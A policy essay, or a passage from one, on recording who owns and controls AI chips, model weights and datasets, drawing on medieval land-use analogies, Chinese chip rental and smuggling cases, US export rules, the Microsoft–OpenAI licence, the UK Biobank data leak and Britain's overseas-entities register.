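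A list that names only Amazon should count as misattribution if its purpose is to find out who is training powerful models, but probably not if its purpose is tax or valuing Amazon's business. While the contract lasts, Anthropic decides what the Indiana chips compute and can stop its own work at any time, but Amazon can cut off the machines. A government worried about a training run would want to talk to Anthropic about what the model was for, and to both companies about stopping it.

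The special purpose vehicles are closer to feoffees, because they exist to hold an asset for a company that was already planning to use it. This is why Epoch AI's apparently inconsistent rule makes sense. If a vehicle mainly provides money, the rule attributes its chips to the company behind it, but if a cloud company has a real say over the machines, the rule attributes them to the cloud company. The Tudor courts drew a similar line when they left trustees with active duties outside the Statute of Uses. A modern statute that treated every rented chip as the developer's property would ignore that distinction and hide the cloud company's part in controlling the chip.

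If both parties had to declare their compute, Amazon and Anthropic would each report the Indiana campus, and an official who added the two lists would count 470,000 H100-equivalents twice. A single entry naming both companies, like the one the jurors made for Towcester in 1508, would avoid the double count.

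## Chips used from another country or moved through intermediaries

Amazon and Anthropic are both American companies, so American officials could question either of them about the Indiana campus. Their job is harder when the owner of the chips is in Indonesia and the user is in China. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have kept using them. Some rent chips that another company owns in a third country, which was generally lawful without a licence until November 2026. Others buy chips that intermediaries have smuggled into China.

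### Renting in a third country

INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and scientific research, is one of the best-documented renters. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips it rents in November 2025. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat installed the servers in Jakarta for INF Tech to use. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of about 2,300, equivalent to nearly 6,000 H100s.

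In March 2026 the same newspaper reported a much bigger plan by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani. That would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

Neither company needed to import a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters still had to check that nobody in the chain was on a sanctions list and that the chips were not for a forbidden purpose.

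An American official trying to trace INF Tech's chips at the end of 2025 would probably have found Aivres listed as the customer in Nvidia's sales records. Epoch AI explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to the immediate customer, which is often a server assembler. Aivres's records would have led to Indosat. There would have been no export licence, because a sale to an Indonesian company did not need one. A register of owners would correctly have listed Indosat. INF Tech ran the work, but its name might have appeared only in its contract with Indosat.

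This is the same misattribution as at the Indiana campus, but here a foreign company holds the document naming the user and may have no duty to show it to an American official.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has a good figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post that starts from Epoch AI's ownership data, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most they could be using, and the true number is probably far lower. The post's author knew of no cloud company that disclosed how much it rents to Chinese companies, publicly or to the American government.

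Epoch AI's figures for China leave out rented foreign compute. They cover chips that Chinese companies bought, with a separate estimate for smuggled ones, and come to about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even the lowest estimate of rented compute would raise that by a third. The China entry therefore doesn't show how much compute Chinese developers can use for training, just as a list of chip owners doesn't show how much Anthropic can use.

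### Chips that the buyer passes on

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the largest smuggling prosecution so far, in which the Justice Department charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Supermicro's customer on paper was a firm that prosecutors call Company-1. They allege that brokers then moved most of the servers to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025.

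Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many machines. A buyer's lack of space for its servers is a reasonable sign that somebody else will use them, much as a country parson's holding a knight's castle suggested that somebody else had the use of it.

Some smaller cases are similar. About 400 older A100 chips went through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that prosecutors say had never done any real-estate business. A plea deal in another case, involving a company called Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

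The table compares INF Tech's rental with the Supermicro case as prosecutors describe it.

| | INF Tech's rental | The alleged Supermicro diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer in the sale records | Aivres, then Indosat | Company-1 |
| Export licence | None needed in 2025 | None for China, where one was needed |
| Owner on paper | Indosat | Company-1 |
| Real owner | Indosat | Buyers in China |
| Who ran the work | INF Tech | Mostly unknown |

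The diverted servers involve both kinds of error. The sale records misattribute them to Company-1, and a list of chips in China based on lawful sales omits them. An inspector who visited Company-1 could have found them missing. At Indosat, an inspector would have found every rack in place and would have needed to ask who the customer was to learn anything about INF Tech.

Feoffees kept the land, and their arrangement was usually legal. Company-1's case is closer to a conveyance that the knight T. de St Edmunds challenged in 1371, when he had to prove a promise that was not in the deed. Prosecutors must also prove an understanding that is not in the paperwork, though missing servers are better evidence than he had.

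### The allegations about Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI puts the missing 50,000 at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips, and American prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November 2026. Because the evidence is weaker than an indictment, Epoch's model allows for none of the missing chips having gone to China. Some could have been in transit or arrived after the count.

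Megaspeed replied that there was "no evidence" of illegal transfers. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that the Bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and confirmed this. Nvidia has also called the claims "debunked". According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), Megaspeed hired outside lawyers in November 2026 to investigate, while maintaining that no verifiable evidence supported the press reports.

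The official account is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspectors had cleared Megaspeed. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the Bureau's agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore has been running its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

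On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had occurred.

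Sale records and a register of owners would both list Megaspeed as the owner of all 136,000 chips. This is presumably correct for the 86,000 that Nvidia counted, though an official would need the customer list to find out who was using them. For the rest, both records would be the same whether or not Megaspeed still had the chips.

### Estimating the smuggled total

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure using two methods.

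One starts with the publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has detected. For a rough version, suppose that half the alleged chips reached China and that a quarter of all smuggling comes to light:

141,000 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000.

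The estimate ranges from 176,000 if four-fifths is detected to 1.4 million if only a tenth is. Epoch AI's central guess, that a quarter is detected, relies partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply well to chips. Its full calculation, which treats each case separately, gives about 530,000.

The other method starts with sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors that journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000, with an even wider range. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first method but is closer to the second method's result, because a long tail of very high values in both sets of results raises the average.

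Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as with the two matching valuations of Great Ashfield. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The analyst Aqib Zakaria started from that figure to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method of counting vendors. CNAS drew partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings, and CNAS (2025) described the data on sellers' stock as "patchy and likely unreliable".

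Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs, but less reason to hide the shipment from Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. Countries can also classify the same shipment differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole $3.2 billion gap.

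### The half-ownership rule

The Entity List traditionally covered only the companies named on it. A subsidiary could often buy what its listed parent could not, unless it was acting as a front for the parent. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by companies on the Entity List or certain other lists.

Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, explains the arithmetic. If one listed company owns 35 per cent of company C and another owns 15 per cent, C is restricted. If C owns half of company D, then D is restricted too, although the listed companies' combined stake in D is only

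50% × 50% = 25%.

An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must get a licence before shipping. This rule puts the work of tracing ownership on the seller, who wants the sale to go through and can ask the customer for documents.

But the test is ownership, so the rule doesn't automatically cover a company that a listed firm controls while owning less than half of it. It would not have covered Sir Hugh, because his feoffees owned his manors outright. A large minority stake is only a warning sign that calls for more checks. The rule also leaves out companies based in the United States. Aivres is based there and is reportedly one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so it would have been exempt on both grounds.

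The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after trade talks in which China agreed to suspend its new restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The rule would have returned automatically a year later, but the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, officials have to list subsidiaries one by one, as they did with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

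### Bringing rented chips under export control

The half-ownership rule would not have stopped INF Tech's rental, because INF Tech was not buying anything. Members of Congress had been trying to deal with rentals directly. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it lapsed without a Senate vote. In January 2026 the House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The new bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology much as it controls exports.

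In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security used its existing powers instead. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. The Bureau is still regulating the chips and not the connection to them, so the bill would probably reach further.

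"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is around one per cent of the threshold in the American reporting duty of 2023. INF Tech's racks would exceed the lower figure more than seven times over. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that share work over a network count as one, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting that work between sites. The 2023 order was weaker because its threshold applied only to single sites.

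The Bureau also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre starts renting to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived, even though nobody has sold or moved them. A rule like this would have covered a switch like the one at Colossus 1 if the new tenant had been Chinese. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's statements about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

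A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. A new sale like the one to Indosat would therefore need a licence on two grounds.

Like the statute of 1489, the new rule is based on who benefits, but American officials have little power over INF Tech, so they have required the chip seller and the data centre to investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. A licence application would presumably have to name that customer, and the licence would then be the first official American record to connect the chips with the company using them.

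It might still not show what the chips were doing. The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks videos for social media users. ByteDance runs one of the largest, and could use similar chips to recommend videos or to train a general-purpose model. To apply the exemption, somebody has to know which it is doing.

### Restricting rental or supervising it

In favor of restriction, the Bureau argues that a company barred from receiving chips should not be able to get the same computing power by logging in from abroad. It worries about models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The argument is strongest for training, because a developer can take the finished model home and keep it even after losing access to the chips.

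One argument for allowing rental is that a chip's owner can switch it off while it is rented, but permanently loses control of it if it is smuggled. A cloud company also knows who pays for its machines and roughly how much they are used, so a government could learn much more about rented compute than about chips inside China. Banning rental could also send more customers to smugglers or Chinese chip makers. There is evidently demand for rental, since Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported shortly before the rule came out that Chinese AI firms were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

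But before November 2026 hardly any of this supervision existed, so officials could not monitor rental even though it was open. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using compute without something like a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. The enormous range in estimates of rented compute supports this argument.

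The new rule could provide some of that supervision, because the Bureau will consider applications case by case rather than ban rental outright. If it grants a fair number of licences, with conditions, it will build a list of which Chinese companies rent large amounts of compute, and where. If it refuses nearly every application, honest data centre operators will stop applying, and the list will contain very little.

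## Model weights and data that more than one party can use

When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it gave up the use of those chips. Model weights and datasets, however, are files, so a company can send someone a copy and keep using its own. The recipient can also use the files and pass on further copies.

Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, somebody could move it in

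(10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about thirteen minutes. The new holder would still need chips to run it, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each could hold the whole model. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips starts to apply at about 760 H100s, so a record of large clusters would not reveal a copy running on sixteen.

An earl with obedient feoffees could decide what happened on his land and keep other people off it. If five companies have copies of the same weights, each can decide what its own copy does, but perhaps none can stop the other four from using theirs. A record with room for only one name would then list one company correctly and omit the other four.

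### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

OpenAI owns its models, as far as anyone can own weights. It is doubtful whether copyright protects numbers that no person wrote, so developers rely heavily on secrecy and contracts.

Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that Microsoft kept this stake when the companies changed their agreement in April 2026. Shareholders do not own a company's assets, so the stake gives Microsoft no title to OpenAI's models. Microsoft does profit from the models, partly because OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

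Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence to use OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company, although they will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud.

Microsoft (2025) had described the licence in more detail the previous October. Microsoft kept rights to model weights and to the code for running and fine-tuning models (further training that adjusts a finished model). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner, in 2030 or whenever an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. That earlier end date also applied to models meant only for research or internal use, because the companies counted them as research.

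Under those terms, Microsoft's rights could depend on what OpenAI intended to do with a model. If OpenAI trained one for its own researchers and later decided to sell access to it, Microsoft's rights would presumably then last until 2032, even though nobody had moved or altered the file. Microsoft did not mention this clause in April, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still applies.

Microsoft also did not say in either announcement who keeps the weight files. The machines it uses to run OpenAI's models must hold working copies. But Microsoft's staff may not be able to read the files or copy them elsewhere, because a cloud company can set up its systems to prevent its own engineers from doing so.

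Microsoft can probably change the models. It kept rights to fine-tuning code, which it would have little reason to do otherwise. The October agreement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it tried to build AGI from OpenAI's technology, which implies that it is allowed to build on that technology. OpenAI can presumably withdraw a model from its own service, but it is unclear from the announcements whether Microsoft would have to withdraw it too.

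An older version of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI suggests that taking back a shared model could be harder than withholding the next one. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board could once have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, but Microsoft could still have used the models it already had.

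### Hosted models and published weights

Most businesses that use an advanced model never receive its weights. An insurer that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud sends text to Amazon's machines and gets text back. It could truthfully declare that it holds no weights, and it would be left without the model if it cancelled its contract.

The developer may not have access to that copy either. Amazon has said that Bedrock, its service for selling access to models, copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter. Anthropic owns the model and has its own copies, while Amazon has custody of the copy the insurer uses. A record of who holds Claude should name both companies but not the insurer.

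Fine-tuning complicates this because some cloud companies let a customer adjust a hosted model with its own data, creating a version that only that customer may use. The customer decides what the version is for but never has the file. This arrangement is fairly close to a medieval use, with the cloud company as feoffee.

A developer can also publish its weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. Nobody can list the holders of such a model. The sites that host it can count downloads, but one company may download it many times and another may get a copy from someone else. OpenAI cannot recall the copies, and its licence lets people alter them and pass them on. A register could usefully record only the version, the release date and the fact that the model is public.

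In February 2023 Meta tried to limit the release of its first LLaMA model to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. Meta's list of approved researchers then no longer showed everyone who had the model, though it may still have been accurate as a record of whom Meta had approved.

### UK Biobank's list of approved users

The same thing has happened with data. UK Biobank is a research database with genetic, lifestyle and health information about half a million British volunteers. Since 2012 it has let approved researchers around the world use the data, with names and addresses removed. Each institution signs a contract not to pass the data on, and each researcher has to register.

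On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. In a review published in June, UK Biobank (2026) reported that its staff had checked more than 160 listings. Most offered only analysis services or published statistics, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one seller described records on all 500,000 participants.

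The staff traced that listing from the seller's screenshots to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China. The project's leader reported that a postgraduate not registered on the project had logged in with a registered colleague's account, exported the data and offered it for sale. Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation, involving a temporary employee, for another listing.

If these accounts are right, the list of approved users failed in two ways. The login records would have shown the registered colleague exporting the data, which is a misattribution, and the person who had the exported copy was not on the list, which is an omission. The list helped UK Biobank find the right hospital, but it could not identify the person.

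The remaining listing included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when that hospital obtained a dataset from the seller, the data had come from a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank had no clear explanation for this by June.

UK Biobank relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and could not independently verify them. A project leader might prefer to blame a student or a temporary worker, although even admitting that a colleague had shared an account was unflattering. In medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, campaigners called the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic". UK Biobank's own committee wrote the review, but it acknowledged these gaps. An independent risk expert who advised the committee said that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales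 listings without the tip-off. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

Institutions also had to file a report each year confirming that everyone with access was registered. The review describes these declarations as "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, but an annual report can't track access in real time. An institution could also have filed its report honestly without knowing that two colleagues shared a password.

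### Copies that nobody has accounted for

UK Biobank let most researchers download data until mid-2024. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download it and were supposed to delete their copies when their projects ended. By June 2026, about 700 institutions had not confirmed the deletion. Some researchers had also accidentally posted data on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. A takedown notice does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

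UK Biobank then arranged for KPMG, an accounting firm, and BSI, a standards and inspection company, to gather evidence of deletion from about 1,000 institutions, according to its procurement notice *Data deletion Inspections* (2026). Inspection is better than asking researchers to tick a box, but inspectors can find a forgotten copy more easily than they can prove that no other copy exists.

Institutions have a strong reason to say that they have deleted everything. In *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive told researchers that only institutions that had met their deletion obligations would get access to its online research platform when it reopened (Collins, 2026). Careful institutions will search their old drives because of this, but others may sign that they have deleted everything without checking.

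The platform was supposed to make such promises less important. Since 2024 nearly all new projects have had to analyse the data there, much as the insurer uses a model without receiving its weights. But researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether the results contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings altered the data before exporting it, presumably so that it would pass as results. It suspended the platform in April and planned to have staff check exports until it automated the checks in 2027. Checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time employees.

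Even that would not catch every copy. The review warns of a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt an AI model trained on the records to reproduce them. The model's weights might then contain some of the data, but an inspector searching for the original files would not recognise it there.

### Land had one seisin at a time

Sir Hugh, the invented knight, held a manor jointly with his wife, but they shared one seisin and one income. If a jury correctly found that three feoffees had seisin of a manor, it had also established that nobody else did. When UK Biobank learned that a postgraduate had its data, it still could not tell who else had a copy.

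The Crown's remedies also depended on the fact that land cannot be copied. When an escheator took a manor into the king's hands, no one else could collect its profits. Seizing a hard drive with a model's weights on it would stop only the people who had no other copy. A law like the Statute of Uses would not work either, because OpenAI would still have the file after the law transferred title to a model from OpenAI to Microsoft.

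Model weights and data are more like the inquest documents than the land. Several people could have copies of the same verdict, and nobody lost it when somebody else read it. The two versions of the verdict on William Paston differed, and two companies' copies of a model may also differ, for instance after one company fine-tunes its copy.

For models and data, as for land, officials need to ask separately who holds title and who has practical power. When an inquest was late, the chancery asked who had been occupying the land and taking its profits. An official could ask much the same about a model or a dataset, as long as the form had room for several answers and officials did not assume the list was complete.

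### What a record should contain

A useful entry for weights or data would record at least who has custody of the files, who can export or alter them, who has a licence to use them, and what copies are known to exist. The table gives such an entry for two of the cases above.

| | An OpenAI model that Microsoft also offers | Data for the Second Xiangya project |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians | OpenAI, Microsoft and any other cloud company that runs it | UK Biobank, and the hospital, which had downloaded some data |
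| People able to export or alter it | Not public | Registered researchers, and anyone using their accounts |
| Licensees | Microsoft, through 2032; perhaps others | The hospital, for one approved project |
| Known copies | At least one with each custodian | The platform's copy; the hospital's download, which it says it deleted; the postgraduate's export, which the postgraduate was told to delete |

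The second row is the hardest to fill in and probably the most important. A list of people who are *allowed* to export a file would not have included the postgraduate. The record has to come partly from login and export logs, and those may show only which account somebody used. UK Biobank received logs going back to mid-2024, but warned that they might be incomplete.

A developer may also reasonably object that a list of employees who can copy its weights would be very useful to a spy. The developer could instead give the regulator only the number of people and their roles, and let inspectors see the full list on site.

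The record also has to identify the file. A developer could identify model weights by their hash, a short code that is the same for identical files. But fine-tuning the model, or even rounding its numbers, would change the hash. UK Biobank's participant codes worked better, because a few rows in a seller's screenshot were enough to identify a project. The entry for a dataset should also list any models trained on it.

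Finally, the form should let people write "unknown". Some of those 700 institutions may have deleted their copies years ago and ignored the emails, while others may still have the data on a forgotten drive. A list of current holders that left them out would have the same fault as a bare nil return.

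## Britain's register of the owners behind overseas companies

In 2022 Britain set up the Register of Overseas Entities and began asking overseas companies that own British land who is behind them. The Crown had not routinely asked medieval juries who was behind a landholding, so the register is a good test of whether asking directly reveals the beneficial owner. The government had promised a similar register in 2016, and Parliament passed the law within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when ministers wanted to find property belonging to sanctioned Russians.

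### Who files, and what they must say

The duty to register applies to companies and other legal bodies governed by foreign law. Companies House, the agency that keeps Britain's company registers, states in its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) that the duty covers land they bought since 1999 in England and Wales, since December 2014 in Scotland and since September 2022 in Northern Ireland. Existing owners had until 31 January 2023 to file. Clifford Chance's *Register of Overseas Entities* (2022) adds that HM Land Registry, which records title to land, will not enter new buyers as owners until they have filed.

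An overseas company has to name anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of its shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or otherwise has significant influence or control over it. If the company can't identify such a person, it names its managers instead. It can also send a formal notice to anyone it suspects of being an owner. That person has a month to reply, and can go to prison for up to two years for ignoring the notice or lying, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A practical guide to the Register of Overseas Entities*.

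A professional supervised under British money-laundering rules, such as a solicitor, must verify the filing. The Law Society's *Register of overseas entities* warned its members that this meant vouching for "intangible elements such as the exercise of control". A verifier can check an owner's identity against a passport, but has no document that proves nobody else controls the company. Since January 2023 verifiers have been able to rely on a source connected to the owner when deciding which test the owner meets, much as juries relied on a family's own papers.

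A company that fails to register cannot easily sell or lease its property or borrow against it. It also risks a penalty of up to £2,500 a day, according to Shoosmiths' *Register of overseas entities when will fines be imposed*. Ross Martin's *Delay in issuing fines to overseas entities* also mentions prison sentences of up to five years.

### The 2023 study

Researchers from the London School of Economics, the University of Warwick and the Centre for Public Data tested the register about six months after the deadline (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023, *Catch me if you can*). They compared the Land Registry's public list of 152,000 properties in England and Wales held by overseas companies with the public filings at Companies House. The two sources had no reference numbers in common, so the researchers matched company names, allowing for differences in spelling.

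About 5,500 companies on the Land Registry's list had no match. Some had a good reason. About 300 had bought before 1999, and up to 800 might already have sold. After checking a sample of 100 names by hand, the researchers estimated that their program had missed at most 1,100 real matches. That leaves

5,500 − 300 − 800 − 1,100 = 3,300

companies that should have registered and had not, or about 12 per cent of all the overseas companies involved. The true figure could have been as high as 4,900. These are omissions, and the researchers could find them only because the Land Registry had a separate list.

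Most of the problem, however, was with companies that had registered. The researchers passed a property only if the public could identify somebody who really benefited from it and could rule out undisclosed owners. On that test, 109,000 properties, or 71 per cent, failed.

That test is demanding because it counts information as missing if Companies House has it but does not publish it. It also requires the register to show who benefits from the property, whereas the government argued that the register was only meant to show who owns the company. Judged by the government's own aims, 31 per cent of the properties still failed. That is also a bad result, and it is the better figure for anyone designing a register for officials to use.

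Trusts were involved in at least 69,000 of the 109,000 failures. The information a reader saw depended on how the trust was set up, as the table shows for a house owned by an overseas company in 2023.

| Arrangement | Name on the public register | Did the government know who benefited? |
|---|---|---|
| One person owns the company | That person | Yes |
| Five people own 20 per cent each | The company's managers | No |
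| A regulated trust company owns it for a family | The trust company | Yes, from the filing |
| An unregulated private trust company owns it for a family | The trust company's shareholders | Not from this register |
| The overseas company is itself the trustee | Its own shareholders | Only if it had to register the trust with the tax authority |

The private trust company is a particularly bad case because the filing named people who might have no stake in the house and didn't mention that a trust existed. Advani and colleagues could not count these cases because the rules kept the trustee's name out of the data. Parliament closed this gap later in 2023.

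By searching company names for words like "trustee" and "nominee", they did find at least 700 overseas companies that seemed to be trustees themselves. These companies held 18,000 properties, and no part of government had the details of the trust for about 17,000 of them. The UK Government (2026) has since said it will extend the tax authority's trust register to all overseas trusts holding UK land.

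Another 2,300 companies named no beneficial owner. Most stated that they had not identified one, which is the modern equivalent of a nil return. Such a statement could be true, as with the five people in the table, but the verifier did not have to check it. The researchers wanted to lower the threshold from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, so that a company would need more than twenty owners for all of them to stay off the register.

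Companies could also name other companies as their owners. About 3,700 named another registered overseas company, and in 77 per cent of these cases that company's own entry did not give a valid answer either.

### Asking about trusts, and checking identities

Since 31 August 2025, members of the public have been able to ask Companies House for the unpublished trust details, at £55 for each overseas company. At first, applicants had to give the trust's name, which they were unlikely to know. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight.

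The government dropped that requirement in July 2026, as Mishcon de Reya's *Register of Overseas Entities* (2026) explains. Companies House can now also withhold a child's details and release the rest, whereas a child's involvement could previously block the whole request. But anyone asking about more than one company must still explain in writing why they suspect a trust of money laundering, tax evasion or a similar offence. A researcher therefore couldn't use this route to repeat the 2023 study with the missing trust information included.

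In November 2025 Companies House also began compulsory identity checks on the directors and controlling owners of UK companies. These checks matter for overseas companies because an overseas company can name a UK company as its owner without naming the people behind it. A year later 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026).

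Bomare, Collin and Nappert (2026) found in *Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* that making identity checks compulsory raised verification by 46 percentage points among owners who were also directors. But companies became 5 to 13 percentage points more likely to use a loophole that postponed the check by up to a year. Professional firms can check identities for their clients, and the riskiest tenth of these firms did 41 per cent of such checks on owners based abroad.

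Even a perfect identity check confirms only that the named person is who they claim to be, so a front man with a genuine passport would pass.

### Fines that few companies paid

By the end of March 2026, Companies House had issued 445 penalties totalling £23 million for failing to register, and had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. Scottish Financial News' *UK collects just 3% of fines from offshore firms*, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that only 14 companies had paid, for a total of £700,000. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* lists one new penalty for failing to register in that year and none in the year before, when enforcement was paused for part of the year.

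Companies House can ask a court for a charge on the property, so that it gets paid when the owner sells, and can then apply to force a sale. This should work better than sending a bill to a company in the British Virgin Islands. The ban on selling is a threat to an investor, but not to a family that intends to keep a house for thirty years.

Fines for bad answers are rarer still. McDougall (2026), the business minister, told Parliament in *Foreign Companies* that Companies House had identified no cases of beneficial ownership non-compliance in 2025, and so had issued no penalties for it. This is partly because a company may lawfully name its managers if it cannot identify its owners, but it is hard to believe that every other filing was correct.

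Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, looked at the same register and reached a very different result. Its *Beneficial ownership*, published in January 2026, covers nearly 100,000 properties worth about £460 billion. According to GB News' *Foreign owners 'hiding' £190billion worth of UK property across 45,000 homes*, 45,000 of them, worth £190 billion, have hidden owners. Tax Policy Associates found that trusts which do not declare the true owner hold over a fifth of all the properties. The two studies counted different numbers of properties and used different tests, so the fall from 71 per cent in 2023 to about 45 per cent doesn't show that the register improved.

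Scotland has a separate register of people who control land, including by contract. Its focus on control is closer to what a compute regulator would ask about, but the register has had even less success. In *Two Thirds of Overseas Entities fail to comply with Transparency Law*, Wightman (2026) counted 956 overseas owners who had not complied, and reported such cases to the police, but no prosecutions followed.

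Still, the British register seems to have changed buyers' behaviour. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, in *The End of Londongrad?*, found that after the government announced the law, property purchases by companies in tax havens fell relative to those by other foreign companies. Perhaps dishonest buyers stayed away, but some may instead have switched to UK companies controlled by trusts, which Transparency International UK's *Trust issues* describes as one way around the rules.

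### The American exemption

The United States briefly had a broader law. From January 2024, many American companies had to report their owners to the Treasury's financial crime unit, which did not publish the reports. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, presenting the change as relief for small businesses. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country were still required to report. Tax Justice Network's *New article explores why the fight for beneficial ownership transparency isn't over* (2025) argues that loopholes had already left very few companies covered.

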